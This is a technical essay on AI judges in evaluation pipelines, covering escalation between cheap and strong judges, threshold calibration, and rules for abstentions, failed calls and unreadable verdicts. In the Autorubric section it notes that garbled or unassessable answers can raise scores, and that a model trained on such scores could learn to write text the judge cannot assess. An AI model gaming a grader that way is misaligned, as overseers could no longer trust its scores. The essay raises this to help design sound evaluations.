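A better-informed judge can be the same model with search results added to its prompt, as in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). The judge in that paper decides whether a model's answer to a factual question is correct, without a reference answer. It first outputs "true" or "false" without search results, and the program measures its uncertainty from the probabilities of the two words. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold t₁, the verdict stands. Otherwise the program searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. The second verdict stands if its uncertainty is at or below another threshold, t₂. If not, the chain abstains.

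The program calibrates the two thresholds together, because t₁ affects which questions reach the second stage. It runs every calibration question both with and without the search results, so for any pair of thresholds it can count how many questions the chain would decide and how many of those verdicts would be wrong. From these counts it computes an upper bound on the error rate, as in the example with 59 questions. It keeps the pair that decides the most questions among those whose bound is no higher than the target. In Jung and colleagues' method, every judge has to meet the target separately. Here the target applies to the verdicts of both stages combined, so a very reliable first stage can make up for a weaker second one.

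The bound is valid for any pair of thresholds, t₁ and t₂, fixed in advance. As long as the judge and the search engine return the same thing each time, whether the chain decides a question, and whether it is right, then depends only on that question. The calibration questions are independent draws, so each decided question has the same probability of error, independent of the others, as the bound assumes.

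This argument fails when we search for the best pair of thresholds. With 1,000 calibration questions, each threshold has up to 1,000 useful values, so there are up to a million pairs. Each bound can fail with a probability of up to 5%, so some pairs will look safer than they are, and choosing the passing pair with the highest coverage is likely to select one of them. Because the search covers every pair, it lacks the protection of fixed-sequence testing.

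The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of pairs. For a million pairs, that leaves 0.000005% for each, and a pair needs 328 error-free examples instead of 59 to bring its bound under 5%. The table shows how this affects coverage when the target error rate is 20% and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both writes and judges the answers.

| Questions from | Memory only | With web evidence | With web evidence, corrected for the search |
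|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |

The correction makes little difference on the two easier sets, but it removes the whole gain on Natural Questions. Badshah and colleagues consider it far too strict, because neighboring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same questions and so do not create a million separate chances of error. They use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results, and the average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. However, these are averages over 100 random splits of the data, and individual splits can exceed the target even when the average does not.

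It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the evidence. When the researchers asked the judge whether its first verdict was right, without giving it any new information, coverage on HotpotQA rose only from 5% to 7%. When they used the second-stage prompt but left the space for search results blank, coverage reached 57%, compared with 74% with real results. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA, and a little over half of it on TriviaQA, therefore appeared with the new prompt alone, although the researchers credit the retrieved evidence.

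Search results also made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the dataset, often because the pages were only partly relevant or disagreed with each other. The second threshold lets the chain abstain on such questions. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, the old and new lists of pages overlapped by less than half, but the old thresholds still kept the average error rates below their targets.

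In this study, another model identified errors by comparing each answer with a reference answer. The accuracy of these labels limits how well a chain can be calibrated. When the researchers required an exact match in wording instead, many correct answers counted as wrong, and one judge's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero.

### A cheap judge backed by a strong one

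*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation with recent models. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no text. In the paper's timing test, it cost about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra, the strong judge. The program shows JEV each pair of responses in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the higher average is at least 0.9, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing JEV's answer, and its verdict is final.

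The researchers chose the threshold on 96 labelled pairs and fixed it before looking at results for 1,610 others. On those 1,610 pairs, the chain was right 93.4% of the time and GPT-6 alone 92.5%, a gain of 0.9 points with an uncertainty interval of 0.2 to 1.7. The chain escalated 31% of the pairs and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone.

A chain can beat its strongest judge because the judges make different mistakes. On the 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary preferences, JEV was right on 60 pairs that GPT-6 got wrong, while GPT-6 was right on 54 that JEV got wrong. Most of JEV's errors were on low-confidence pairs, which the chain passed to GPT-6.

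Some of this advantage may come from faulty labels. In a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs, the two judges disagreed on 29. A member of the team re-judged these without seeing the labels or the judges' outputs, and agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5. Corrected labels could therefore shrink or remove the chain's lead, so the saving is better supported than the gain in accuracy.

The saving also varies with the questions. On the RewardBench pairs among the 1,610, the chain escalated 25% and cost 27% as much as GPT-6. On JudgeBench, where judges must check mathematics, code and logic, it escalated 65% and cost 67% as much. It was also 0.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 there, a difference within the margin of error.

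The researchers then ran the chain live on 570 new pairs from two sets of questions on which JEV is weak. For each set, they used 100 labelled pairs to choose the lowest threshold at which a pessimistic estimate put the chain no more than two points behind GPT-6. These thresholds were 0.95 and 0.99. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the new pairs. The chain escalated 74% of them and was right on 90.2%, the same as GPT-6, at about three quarters of GPT-6's cost. With the original threshold of 0.9, the chain would have scored 0.5 points below GPT-6 at 62% of its cost.

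The pessimistic estimate matters because a small labelled sample can mislead. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, a simpler rule based on the observed difference chose a threshold of 0.7 from the 96 pairs, and the resulting chain lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. In simulations, the simpler rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, regardless of the number of labels. The pessimistic rule did so in about 5% of draws with around 100 labels.

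Unlike Cascaded Selective Evaluation, this chain never abstains at the end. Its target is GPT-6's accuracy, with no fixed limit on errors. In the live test, nearly one verdict in ten was wrong, and the chain marked no questions as unresolved. To flag contested questions, the chain would need a threshold for GPT-6 too.

### Weak first judges and long chains

Escalation saves few calls to the strong judge if the first judge is too weak to settle many items itself. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a chain that began with an open model and passed its low-confidence verdicts to a strong judge. The open model agreed with the strong judge on only 34% to 66% of items, depending on the benchmark. To keep the accepted verdicts 97% accurate on the calibration data, the chain had to escalate 92% to 100% of items. Escalating the same number at random worked about as well, so the model's confidence was a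 poor guide to which items needed the strong judge.

A long chain may not help much either. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested chains built from eight models on five benchmarks of question answering and coding. Chains of two were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. These models answered questions instead of judging answers, and the last one always had to answer, so the result is about accuracy, not coverage. A third judge did increase coverage in Jung and colleagues' main ChatArena chain, where it settled about 11% of all comparisons, which would otherwise have stayed open.

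A chain can also send some abstentions to another judge and stop at others. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, gave each model two confidence thresholds. The program passes the question to the next model if confidence is low, but the whole chain abstains at once if confidence is very low, because questions that are very hard for a small model are often too hard for a large one.

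Suppose the final model would abstain on 30% of questions. Small models might correctly predict a fifth of those abstentions, or 6% of all questions, and wrongly stop on another 1.5%. If stopping early cuts the cost of a question by 90%, total cost falls by 6.75% and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%. In tests on six benchmarks, early abstention lowered cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, and raised the abstention rate by 4.1%. Zellinger and colleagues also combined errors, cost and abstentions into a single loss, which fell by only 2.2% on average, mostly where calls were expensive and the penalty for abstaining was small.

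### When the next call is worth its price

These results suggest that the chain should escalate when the expected reduction in error cost exceeds the price of the call. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove this for a chain of two classifiers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that judge 1 and judge 2 are right about a particular question, and let k be the price of calling judge 2, on the same scale as in Chow's rule. Keeping judge 1's answer then costs 1 − p₁ on average and passing the question on costs k + (1 − p₂), so escalation is cheaper when

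p₂ − p₁ > k.

Li and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of what each avoided error cost. Across 4,850 judgments, with a threshold of 0.9, GPT-6 was right on 75.0% of the escalated items and JEV on 67.7%. The chain escalated 23% of all items, so it gave about 17 more right verdicts per 1,000 judgments than JEV alone, for a total fee of about $2.50. Each avoided error therefore cost about 15 cents, which is expensive if the verdict is one of a million in an average score but cheap if it decides whether an agent may delete a database. The 15 cents is an average, and escalating the items just below the threshold probably avoided fewer errors per dollar.

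The formula also shows why judge 1's confidence is not enough to decide whether to pass a question on. Suppose judge 1 has a 0.55 confidence in its verdict on both a chemistry derivation and a contested joke. A second call carries a penalty of 0.05, and leaving a question open carries a penalty of 0.30. Judge 2 is right about such derivations 95% of the time but has only a 0.55 chance of matching the label on the joke. The table uses these invented figures to give the expected penalty for each choice.

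| Question | Keep judge 1's verdict | Leave it open | Use judge 2's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry derivation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Contested joke | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The chain should pass the derivation to judge 2 but stop at judge 1 for the joke, even though judge 1 is equally unsure about both. Even if judge 2 could also abstain on the joke, passing it on would give a loss of 0.35, higher than the loss from stopping at judge 1.

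Jitkrittum and colleagues show that judge 1's confidence is enough to decide when to call judge 2 if judge 2's reliability is the same on every question. It can mislead when judge 2 is a specialist, when the labels are noisy or when new questions differ from the training data. For those cases, they train a small model to predict where the second classifier will do better, using labelled examples that both classifiers have answered. A chain of judges could do the same with questions that both judges have graded, and call judge 2 only when the predicted gain is larger than k.

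## The case for one rule covering every missing verdict

Both views so far require the program to determine why a verdict is missing. On the third view, the program checks only whether the reply is a verdict. If it isn't, the program does the same thing every time, such as marking the item as failed.

A single rule for every missing verdict suits the people who use the result, because a leaderboard needs a number and an agent needs a yes or a no before it deletes a file. The developer also doesn't have to sort refusals and empty replies into abstentions and failures, a step that software will sometimes get wrong.

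A single conservative rule is also hard to exploit. Suppose a chain fails an answer when judge 1 abstains but calls a more lenient judge when judge 1 times out. Anyone with a weak answer then benefits from padding it until judge 1 times out. Failing the answer in both cases removes that incentive.

### Failing the item or leaving it out

The swink-agent source file *judge.rs*, part of a Rust library for evaluating AI agents, applies the strict version of the rule. It distinguishes network failures, timeouts, replies in the wrong format and a catch-all "other", but gives them all a failing score and records the error's name in the result's details. A verdict must contain a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail, with no value for "cannot tell". A judge therefore cannot abstain without breaking the format, which counts as a fail.

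Even this library distinguishes errors from verdicts in its cache, which stores only verdicts, so an error is never saved as an item's answer. The default retry policy also allows six attempts. But if an outage outlasts the retries, it will look like a sudden drop in the agent's quality to anyone who reads only the scores.

Other evaluations leave the item out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* excludes both abstentions and failed calls from the denominator of a judge's accuracy. Two judges in the same table may then be scored on different items, and a judge that abstains on hard items gets an easier set. The paper's paired comparisons avoid this by using only the items that both judges scored.

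UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for the institute's evaluation software Inspect, leaves every sample without a score out of the accuracy calculation, whatever the cause, but records the causes separately. In its example of four samples, the scorer marks one correct and one incorrect, raises an error on the third and deliberately leaves the fourth unscored. The accuracy is 1/2, because only the first two count. The software still reports one unscored sample and stores the error separately, so a reader can tell that half the samples are missing and why.

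### One criterion that the judge cannot assess

The choice between these rules can decide whether an answer passes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source framework that asks a judge about each criterion in a rubric separately. The judge can return "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", and the developer chooses one of four rules for the last: SKIP (the default), ZERO, PARTIAL or FAIL. When every criterion has a positive weight w, the score is

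score = Σ(v × w) / Σw,

where v is 1 for a met criterion and 0 for an unmet one, and both sums cover only the criteria that the rule keeps.

Take four criteria of equal weight. The judge finds two met and one unmet, and cannot assess the fourth.

| Rule | Treatment of the fourth criterion | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIP | Removed from both sums | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| ZERO | No credit | 2/4 | 0.500 |
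| PARTIAL | Half credit | 2.5/4 | 0.625 |
| FAIL | Counted as a failure | 2/4 | 0.500 |

With a pass mark of 0.6, the answer passes under SKIP and PARTIAL and fails under ZERO and FAIL. If someone could assess the fourth criterion, the true score would be either 0.5 or 0.75. ZERO and FAIL give 0.5. SKIP in effect assumes that the fourth criterion would have scored the average of the other three, and PARTIAL treats a pass and a fail on it as equally likely.

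ZERO and FAIL give the same score here, but they could differ on a criterion with a negative weight, which subtracts points for an error. Suppose an answer meets two of three ordinary criteria, and the judge cannot assess a fourth, which subtracts a point for dangerous advice. A value of zero applies no penalty, so the score is 2/3. If "failure" means the worst outcome, the penalty applies and the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Giving an unassessable criterion a zero is therefore lenient when the criterion deducts points, although it is strict when the criterion awards them.

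SKIP can also reward an unreadable answer. The framework's standard prompt tells the judge to use "cannot assess" rarely, in cases such as missing attachments or garbled text. The person or model that submits the answer often controls both. If the fourth part of the answer above is wrong, the score is 0.5 when the judge can read it and 0.667 when it is garbled. The score rises to a perfect 1 if one criterion is met and the other three are unassessable. If all four are unassessable, there is nothing to average and the software returns 0. A model trained on such scores could learn to write passages that the judge cannot assess.

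FAIL removes this incentive, which is the best argument for a strict rule when the submitter has something to gain. But an attachment may also be missing because the developer's program did not forward it, in which case FAIL lowers the submitter's score for the developer's mistake.

### Charging the judge or the answer

Some developers distinguish a failed call from a malformed reply. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge*, documentation for part of a library used to train and evaluate models, states that a failed judge call is "a distinct outcome, not a wrong answer". If the connection, login or server fails, or the call times out, the software writes the item to a separate file of failures, leaves it out of the average, and can retry it when the run resumes.

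If a reply arrives but the parser cannot read it, NVIDIA counts the answer under evaluation as wrong. Each benchmark sets its own policy for empty replies, presumably because either kind of problem can cause one. The documentation also warns developers to wrap only the judge call in error handling. If the error handling covers the whole scoring step, an ordinary programming error, such as a missing field when the program assembles the prompt, will be recorded as a judge failure.

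As in *Cherry-pick Override*, retrying only failed calls keeps the retries from favoring particular verdicts. The rule for unreadable replies is less fair, because the answer being evaluated loses a point when the judge breaks the format.

Li and colleagues made the same distinction in their study of JEV, but they penalized the judge, counting every invalid output as an error when calculating its accuracy. An output was invalid if, for example, it lacked a required field, used a label outside the permitted set or gave a verdict other than the one to which it assigned the highest probability. They never repaired a reply or asked again in the hope of a better one. They retried only temporary transport failures, up to three attempts in total, and recorded every attempt.

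This is fair because the study measured judges, and a judge that returns unusable output has failed. When a benchmark instead measures the systems that wrote the answers, an unusable reply from the judge is a missing measurement. Li and colleagues used a second rule when they measured the quality of the judges' probabilities. An invalid output has no probabilities to evaluate, so they left it out and reported how many outputs remained.

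Refusals need their own category. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions and measured how often each judge's decision stayed the same. They recorded provider-flagged refusals separately from unparseable output. A parser can't distinguish the two, since neither contains a permitted label, but a refusal means the judge declined the request, while malformed output means it didn't follow the format.

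A stability score that compares a judge's decisions under two wordings shows why a refusal cannot count as one more label. Each item scores 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they differ. If "refused" were a label, a judge that refused every item under both wordings would get a perfect score without having judged anything. If each refusal counted as a mismatch, the same judge would score 0 even though it behaved identically both times. Leaving refusals out bases the score only on items the judge decided under both wordings, and a separate count of refusals shows how often it declined.

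Counting every refusal by the judge as a fail can also distort a comparison between systems. If the judge refuses to grade detailed answers about poisons, for example, a system that answers toxicology questions fully will score below one that answers them vaguely, even if all the full answers are correct.

### How the rule can change a ranking

The choice of rule matters most when some systems cause more missing verdicts than others. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 3,772 questions about medicines. Two were modes of the paper's own system, DrugClaw. Linear mode makes a single pass, while graph mode links claims to evidence and can search again. A judge compared each answer with a reference and returned "Yes", "Partial" or "No", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Their average made up 40% of a composite score, and measures of the cited sources made up the rest.

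With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the verdict was unreadable for 47% of graph mode's answers and 30% of linear mode's. With gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 50% and 35%. The researchers attribute the difference to graph mode's answers, which combine many claims. Their main results leave out the unreadable verdicts, but they also recalculated the composite score counting each one as "No".

| System | Llama judge, left out | Llama judge, counted as "No" | gpt-oss judge, left out | gpt-oss judge, counted as "No" |
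|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.632 | 0.504 | 0.623 | 0.489 |
| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.626 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5 without tools | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.490 |

DrugClaw's graph mode ranks first when unreadable verdicts are left out, and its linear mode ranks first when they count as "No". Wang and colleagues point out that DrugClaw stays on top under both rules, which is true of whichever mode scores higher under each rule. Graph mode falls slightly below GPT-5 when unreadable verdicts count as "No".

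A little algebra shows what each rule assumes. Let m be the share of verdicts that are missing, s the average score among the readable ones and u the average that the missing ones would have had. The average over all answers is then

(1 − m)s + mu.

The average of the missing verdicts, u, could be anything from 0 to 1. Leaving them out assumes that u equals s, the average of the readable verdicts, while counting them as "No" assumes that u is 0. If m is the share of verdicts that are missing, the full average could lie anywhere from (1 − m)s to (1 − m)s + m, a range of width m. With the Llama judge, s was 0.685 for graph mode and 0.656 for linear mode, but the full average could be between 0.36 and 0.83 for graph mode and between 0.46 and 0.76 for linear mode. The second range lies entirely inside the first, so the readable verdicts alone are not enough to tell which mode answers better.

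The missing verdicts were concentrated in DrugClaw's two modes. The seven systems produced 26,404 answers, of which 3,933 lacked a readable verdict from at least one judge, and 3,206 of those came from DrugClaw. The two judges agreed closely, with a κ of 0.88, but that figure covers only answers on which both verdicts were readable, which excludes half of graph mode's answers.

The two judges also returned unreadable verdicts on nearly the same answers. Both returned readable verdicts on 1,871 of graph mode's answers (49.6%), compared with about 27% if their format problems had been independent. When the Llama judge's verdict was unreadable, the other judge's almost always was too, so failover from one to the other would have recovered very little.

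This case gives the one-rule view some support, because the label "failure" was a poor guide to what the chain should do next. Unreadable output is a failure as defined so far, and the usual response to a failure is to try another judge. Here the failures depended on the answer, as abstentions do, and another judge would have failed as well. But the case also shows the limits of any rule for missing verdicts. When nearly half the verdicts on a system are unreadable, the useful step is to fix the judge's output format and grade the answers again.

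### Verdicts that the software makes up

When a judge compares answer A with answer B, there is no failing score to record for a missing verdict, so some programs record one of the two letters. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, paired judges in a debate of up to three rebuttal rounds on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. If the parser could not read a judge's reply in round 1, the software recorded "A". In later rounds, it kept the judge's previous verdict. It did not save the original replies or note which verdicts it had filled in.

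Parsing alone can produce a large rise in accuracy that makes debate seem to help. When Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between round 1 and the final decision. Pairs from the same family and pairs of top models gained only 0.5 to 5 points. To see how parsing can produce such a rise, suppose 40% of round-1 replies are unreadable and counted as "A", which is right for half of them, while 90% of the readable verdicts are right. Accuracy in round 1 is 0.20 + 0.54, or 74%. If every later reply is readable and 90% of those verdicts are right, final accuracy is 90%, a gain of 16 points even if no judge changed its mind.

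Nobody can tell how much of the real gain arose this way without rerunning the experiment. Yang and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive and do not credit it to debate. They recommend that studies report how many replies the parser could read and what the software did with the rest. They also recommend that debate studies keep the original replies and every intermediate verdict.

A parser can also misread a clear verdict. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether small models abandoned correct answers when a user objected. The first batch of 200 verdicts contained 190 "correct" and no "incorrect". The parser had searched each reply for CORRECT before INCORRECT, so it matched the CORRECT inside INCORRECT.

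Every answer had a verdict, so no rule for missing verdicts would have caught this error. The researchers noticed it because a model with 1.5 billion parameters had implausibly been graded correct on every trivia question, and they had read transcripts in which it gave wrong answers. They changed the parser to match whole words and to look for INCORRECT first. They had saved the transcripts, so they only had to repeat the grading, which took minutes.

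Better output formats can prevent many of these problems. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran the same judges on the same items ten times to see how often their verdicts changed. In a pilot, the parser could not read about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of those replies had reached the limit of 4,096 tokens before the verdict, probably because the model was repeating itself, though it had looked as if the judge was ignoring its instructions. Ayyagari had given the model an unusually small reasoning budget, which may have caused the repetition.

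Ayyagari then required structured output, in which the serving software restricts the reply to a fixed set of fields. The explanation still came before the verdict, so the judge could reason first, but the verdict field accepted only "A", "B" or "tie". Unreadable replies fell to nearly zero, and in the main study at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. A run stopped automatically if more than 1% of its replies were unreadable.

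The pilot supports the claim that causes are hard to tell apart, since a truncated reply looked like a badly formatted one until someone investigated. It also shows that investigating can lead to a fix. A rule that silently marks every bad reply as a failure or drops it would have hidden the problem. The permitted values should also include "cannot tell" so that judges can abstain.

### Missing votes in a panel

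A panel of several judges who all vote on every item can often tolerate a missing verdict because the others have still voted. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, summarizes a study in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The judges approved valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About 9.7% of their outputs were malformed or missing.

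The researchers used the votes to estimate how good each model's feedback was. With a majority vote, the largest error in these estimates was 14.8 percentage points. With a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges flag it, the largest error fell to 2.8 points. The veto was also much less sensitive to missing votes. Much of the improvement probably comes from correcting the judges' habit of approving nearly everything, so it doesn't show how well the veto handles missing votes.

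The veto applies one lenient rule to every missing vote. Because a missing vote is not a flag, it has the same effect as an approval. This does little harm when more than four judges would flag a piece of feedback. If five would flag it and two of the 14 votes disappear at random, the veto fails only if both missing votes are flags, which happens 11% of the time.

Counting each missing vote as a flag could make the panel reject items in which no judge had found anything wrong, even though the rule looks more cautious. If every vote had an independent 9.7% chance of being missing, about 4% of items would have at least four missing votes, and the panel would reject them all. If one provider served four of the judges, the panel would reject every item during an outage there. A conservative rule may therefore suit the panel's final decision but not each individual vote.

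### When one rule is enough

One rule is enough for a benchmark if the share of missing verdicts is small compared with the score difference that matters. Suppose two systems score 70% and 67% on their readable verdicts. If 0.2% of the verdicts are missing for each, the possible range for each score is only 0.2 points wide, so no treatment of the missing verdicts can reverse the order. If 5% are missing for each, the ranges are 66.5% to 71.5% and about 63.7% to 68.7%. These overlap, so the missing verdicts could change the order.

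Using one rule for every missing verdict is also fairly safe if verdicts go missing at random. Leaving them out then introduces no bias, and counting them as wrong preserves the ranking of systems if every system loses the same share. A developer can partly check for randomness by comparing the share of missing verdicts across systems. In DrugAudit, the gap between 47% and 30% was a sign that verdicts might not be missing at random.

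The rule works less well inside a chain. If the chain stops whenever judge 1 returns no verdict, a brief network error can leave open a question that judge 1 would have settled on a second try. If the chain calls judge 2 after every missing verdict, it handles network errors well but also sends judge 2 questions that the rubric does not settle, and judge 2 may guess.

One rule fits better at the end of the chain, after any retries and calls to other judges. The person who needs a grade must then receive something, and the same result, whether "fail" or "left out", may suit both an abstention and an outage. An agent's waiting command also needs a default, and whether to block it or let it through depends on the downsides of each.

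Even then, the program should record why each verdict is missing, because a merged count can mislead. Aamir and Bin Adil's results for small models show how, although there the models under evaluation, rather than the judges, sometimes withheld an answer. After a user objected, Qwen and Llama switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about equally often, in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. Qwen withdrew its correct answer without giving another in 1.4% of cases, and Llama did so in 8.2%. Merging the two outcomes gives 43.2% for Qwen and 51.4% for Llama, which suggests that Llama was much easier to sway, even though most of the gap comes from withdrawn answers.

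## How well a judge's abstention tracks its errors

Stopping the chain when a judge abstains and escalating the question to another judge both rely on the judge abstaining mainly where its verdict would have been wrong. If a judge abstains at random, it would have been right on those questions about as often as on any others. Stopping then discards those correct verdicts, and if the judge is usually right, most escalation calls go to questions that didn't need a second look. If a judge never abstains, neither rule has any effect.

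### Ways to obtain the signal

The simplest method is to add a label such as "cannot assess" to the permitted replies. A program can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, or read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" just before it writes one of them. Other methods test whether the verdict is stable, either by calling the judge several times with different examples in the prompt or by showing it the two answers in both orders. A judge that favors whichever answer comes first will contradict itself when the order is reversed.

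Label probabilities are becoming harder to get. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) notes that Claude models have never returned them, that Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.0 Pro, and that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. Developers who run the judge themselves can instead train a probe, a small classifier that estimates confidence from the model's internal states. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), such probes are better calibrated than stated confidence or repeated sampling and need about a tenth of the computation.

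Repeating an identical prompt may reveal little. Li and colleagues found that JEV changed none of its decisions across 96 repeated requests but changed four of 48 when they paraphrased the rubric. A judge that makes the same mistake every time looks certain, so the prompts need to vary.

### Calibration error and AUROC

*Calibration error* measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To compute it, the researcher groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right verdicts in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not help to find errors, and 1 means every wrong verdict has lower confidence than every right one.

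Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for five of them, and four of those are right. It reports 0.8 for the other five, and three of those are right. The calibration error is

0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.15.

Pairing each of the three wrong verdicts with each of the seven right ones gives 21 pairs. The wrong verdict has lower confidence in eight pairs and the same confidence in ten. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62. The table compares this with two other ways of reporting confidence for the same ten verdicts.

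| Reported confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first five, 0.8 for the rest | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 for the first five, 0.6 for the rest | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for all ten | 0 | 0.50 |

The judge in the last row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a chain choose which verdicts to withhold. In the other two rows, abstaining on the second group cuts the error rate from 30% to 20%. A chain therefore depends mostly on AUROC, as long as the developer has labelled examples for choosing the threshold. Calibration matters when a program treats confidence as a probability, as Chow's rule does.

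### Judges offered a way to abstain

Many AI judges hardly ever abstain, even when given an explicit option to do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine AI judges graded answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect. They could also choose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers.

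Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that agreed best with the physicians, never abstained. It disagreed with their consensus on about 12% of answers in a 200-question sample, so no rule for abstentions could have caught those disagreements. The two judges that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, also agreed least with the physicians. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest. The prompt may have discouraged abstention by giving each model the role of an expert medical evaluator, and the researchers used the lowest available reasoning settings.

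*MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that grade responses about images, let them return "N/A" when they could not evaluate a response. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so for nearly half the cases in one category of bias test, but their scores on the remaining cases were about as unreliable as before.

### Unanswerable questions

There is more evidence about models that answer questions than about judges. The two situations are similar when a judge isn't given a fact it needs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models withheld a definite answer to more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

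Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed this rate. Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. The models' written reasoning often contained doubts before a definite final answer. Counting these doubts as abstentions caught more of the unanswerable questions but also produced more false alarms. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many more needless abstentions.

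*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, using 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for robots. The three sizes of GPT 5.4 abstained at similar rates, and higher reasoning effort made abstention less common.

A model can abstain often without abstaining in the right places. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the right answer with a wrong one and asked again. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Only the two largest increases, about 11 points each for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

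Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is available. But a model that does not know the answer may be right to abstain, and some of Astra's abstentions probably prevented errors. The experiment cannot show how many, because the models always had the option to abstain.

### Stated confidence on older and newer judges

Stated confidence can be fairly well calibrated and still fail to identify errors. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.096, compared with 0.185 for its label probabilities. But stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.484 for separating correct judgments from errors, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.741 for label probabilities.

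Newer models do much better. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra stated a probability for each label, and these probabilities predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench, 0.91 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval, a set of answers to check against supplied evidence. JEV's built-in label probabilities were no better at predicting JEV's errors, with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.75 and 0.83.

The wording of the prompt also affects a judge's calibration. Hsiao told judges that they had been overconfident in the past and had them argue for "true" and then for "false" before deciding. On a set of factual accuracy tests, this reduced GPT-5.4's calibration error from 12.7% to 9.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 10.2% to 8.1%, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-4.1's fell from 11.2% to 4.4%, leaving it better calibrated than the two newer models, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy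 on true and false items) dropped by 2.4 points. Hsiao did not measure AUROC, so the study does not establish that the prompt makes errors easier to find.

### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues measure confidence in their chains with Simulated Annotators, which averages a judge's probabilities over five prompts. Each prompt contains five past choices by a different person, so the judge in effect imitates five people. If its preference changes with the person it imitates, the average moves toward 0.5 and confidence falls.

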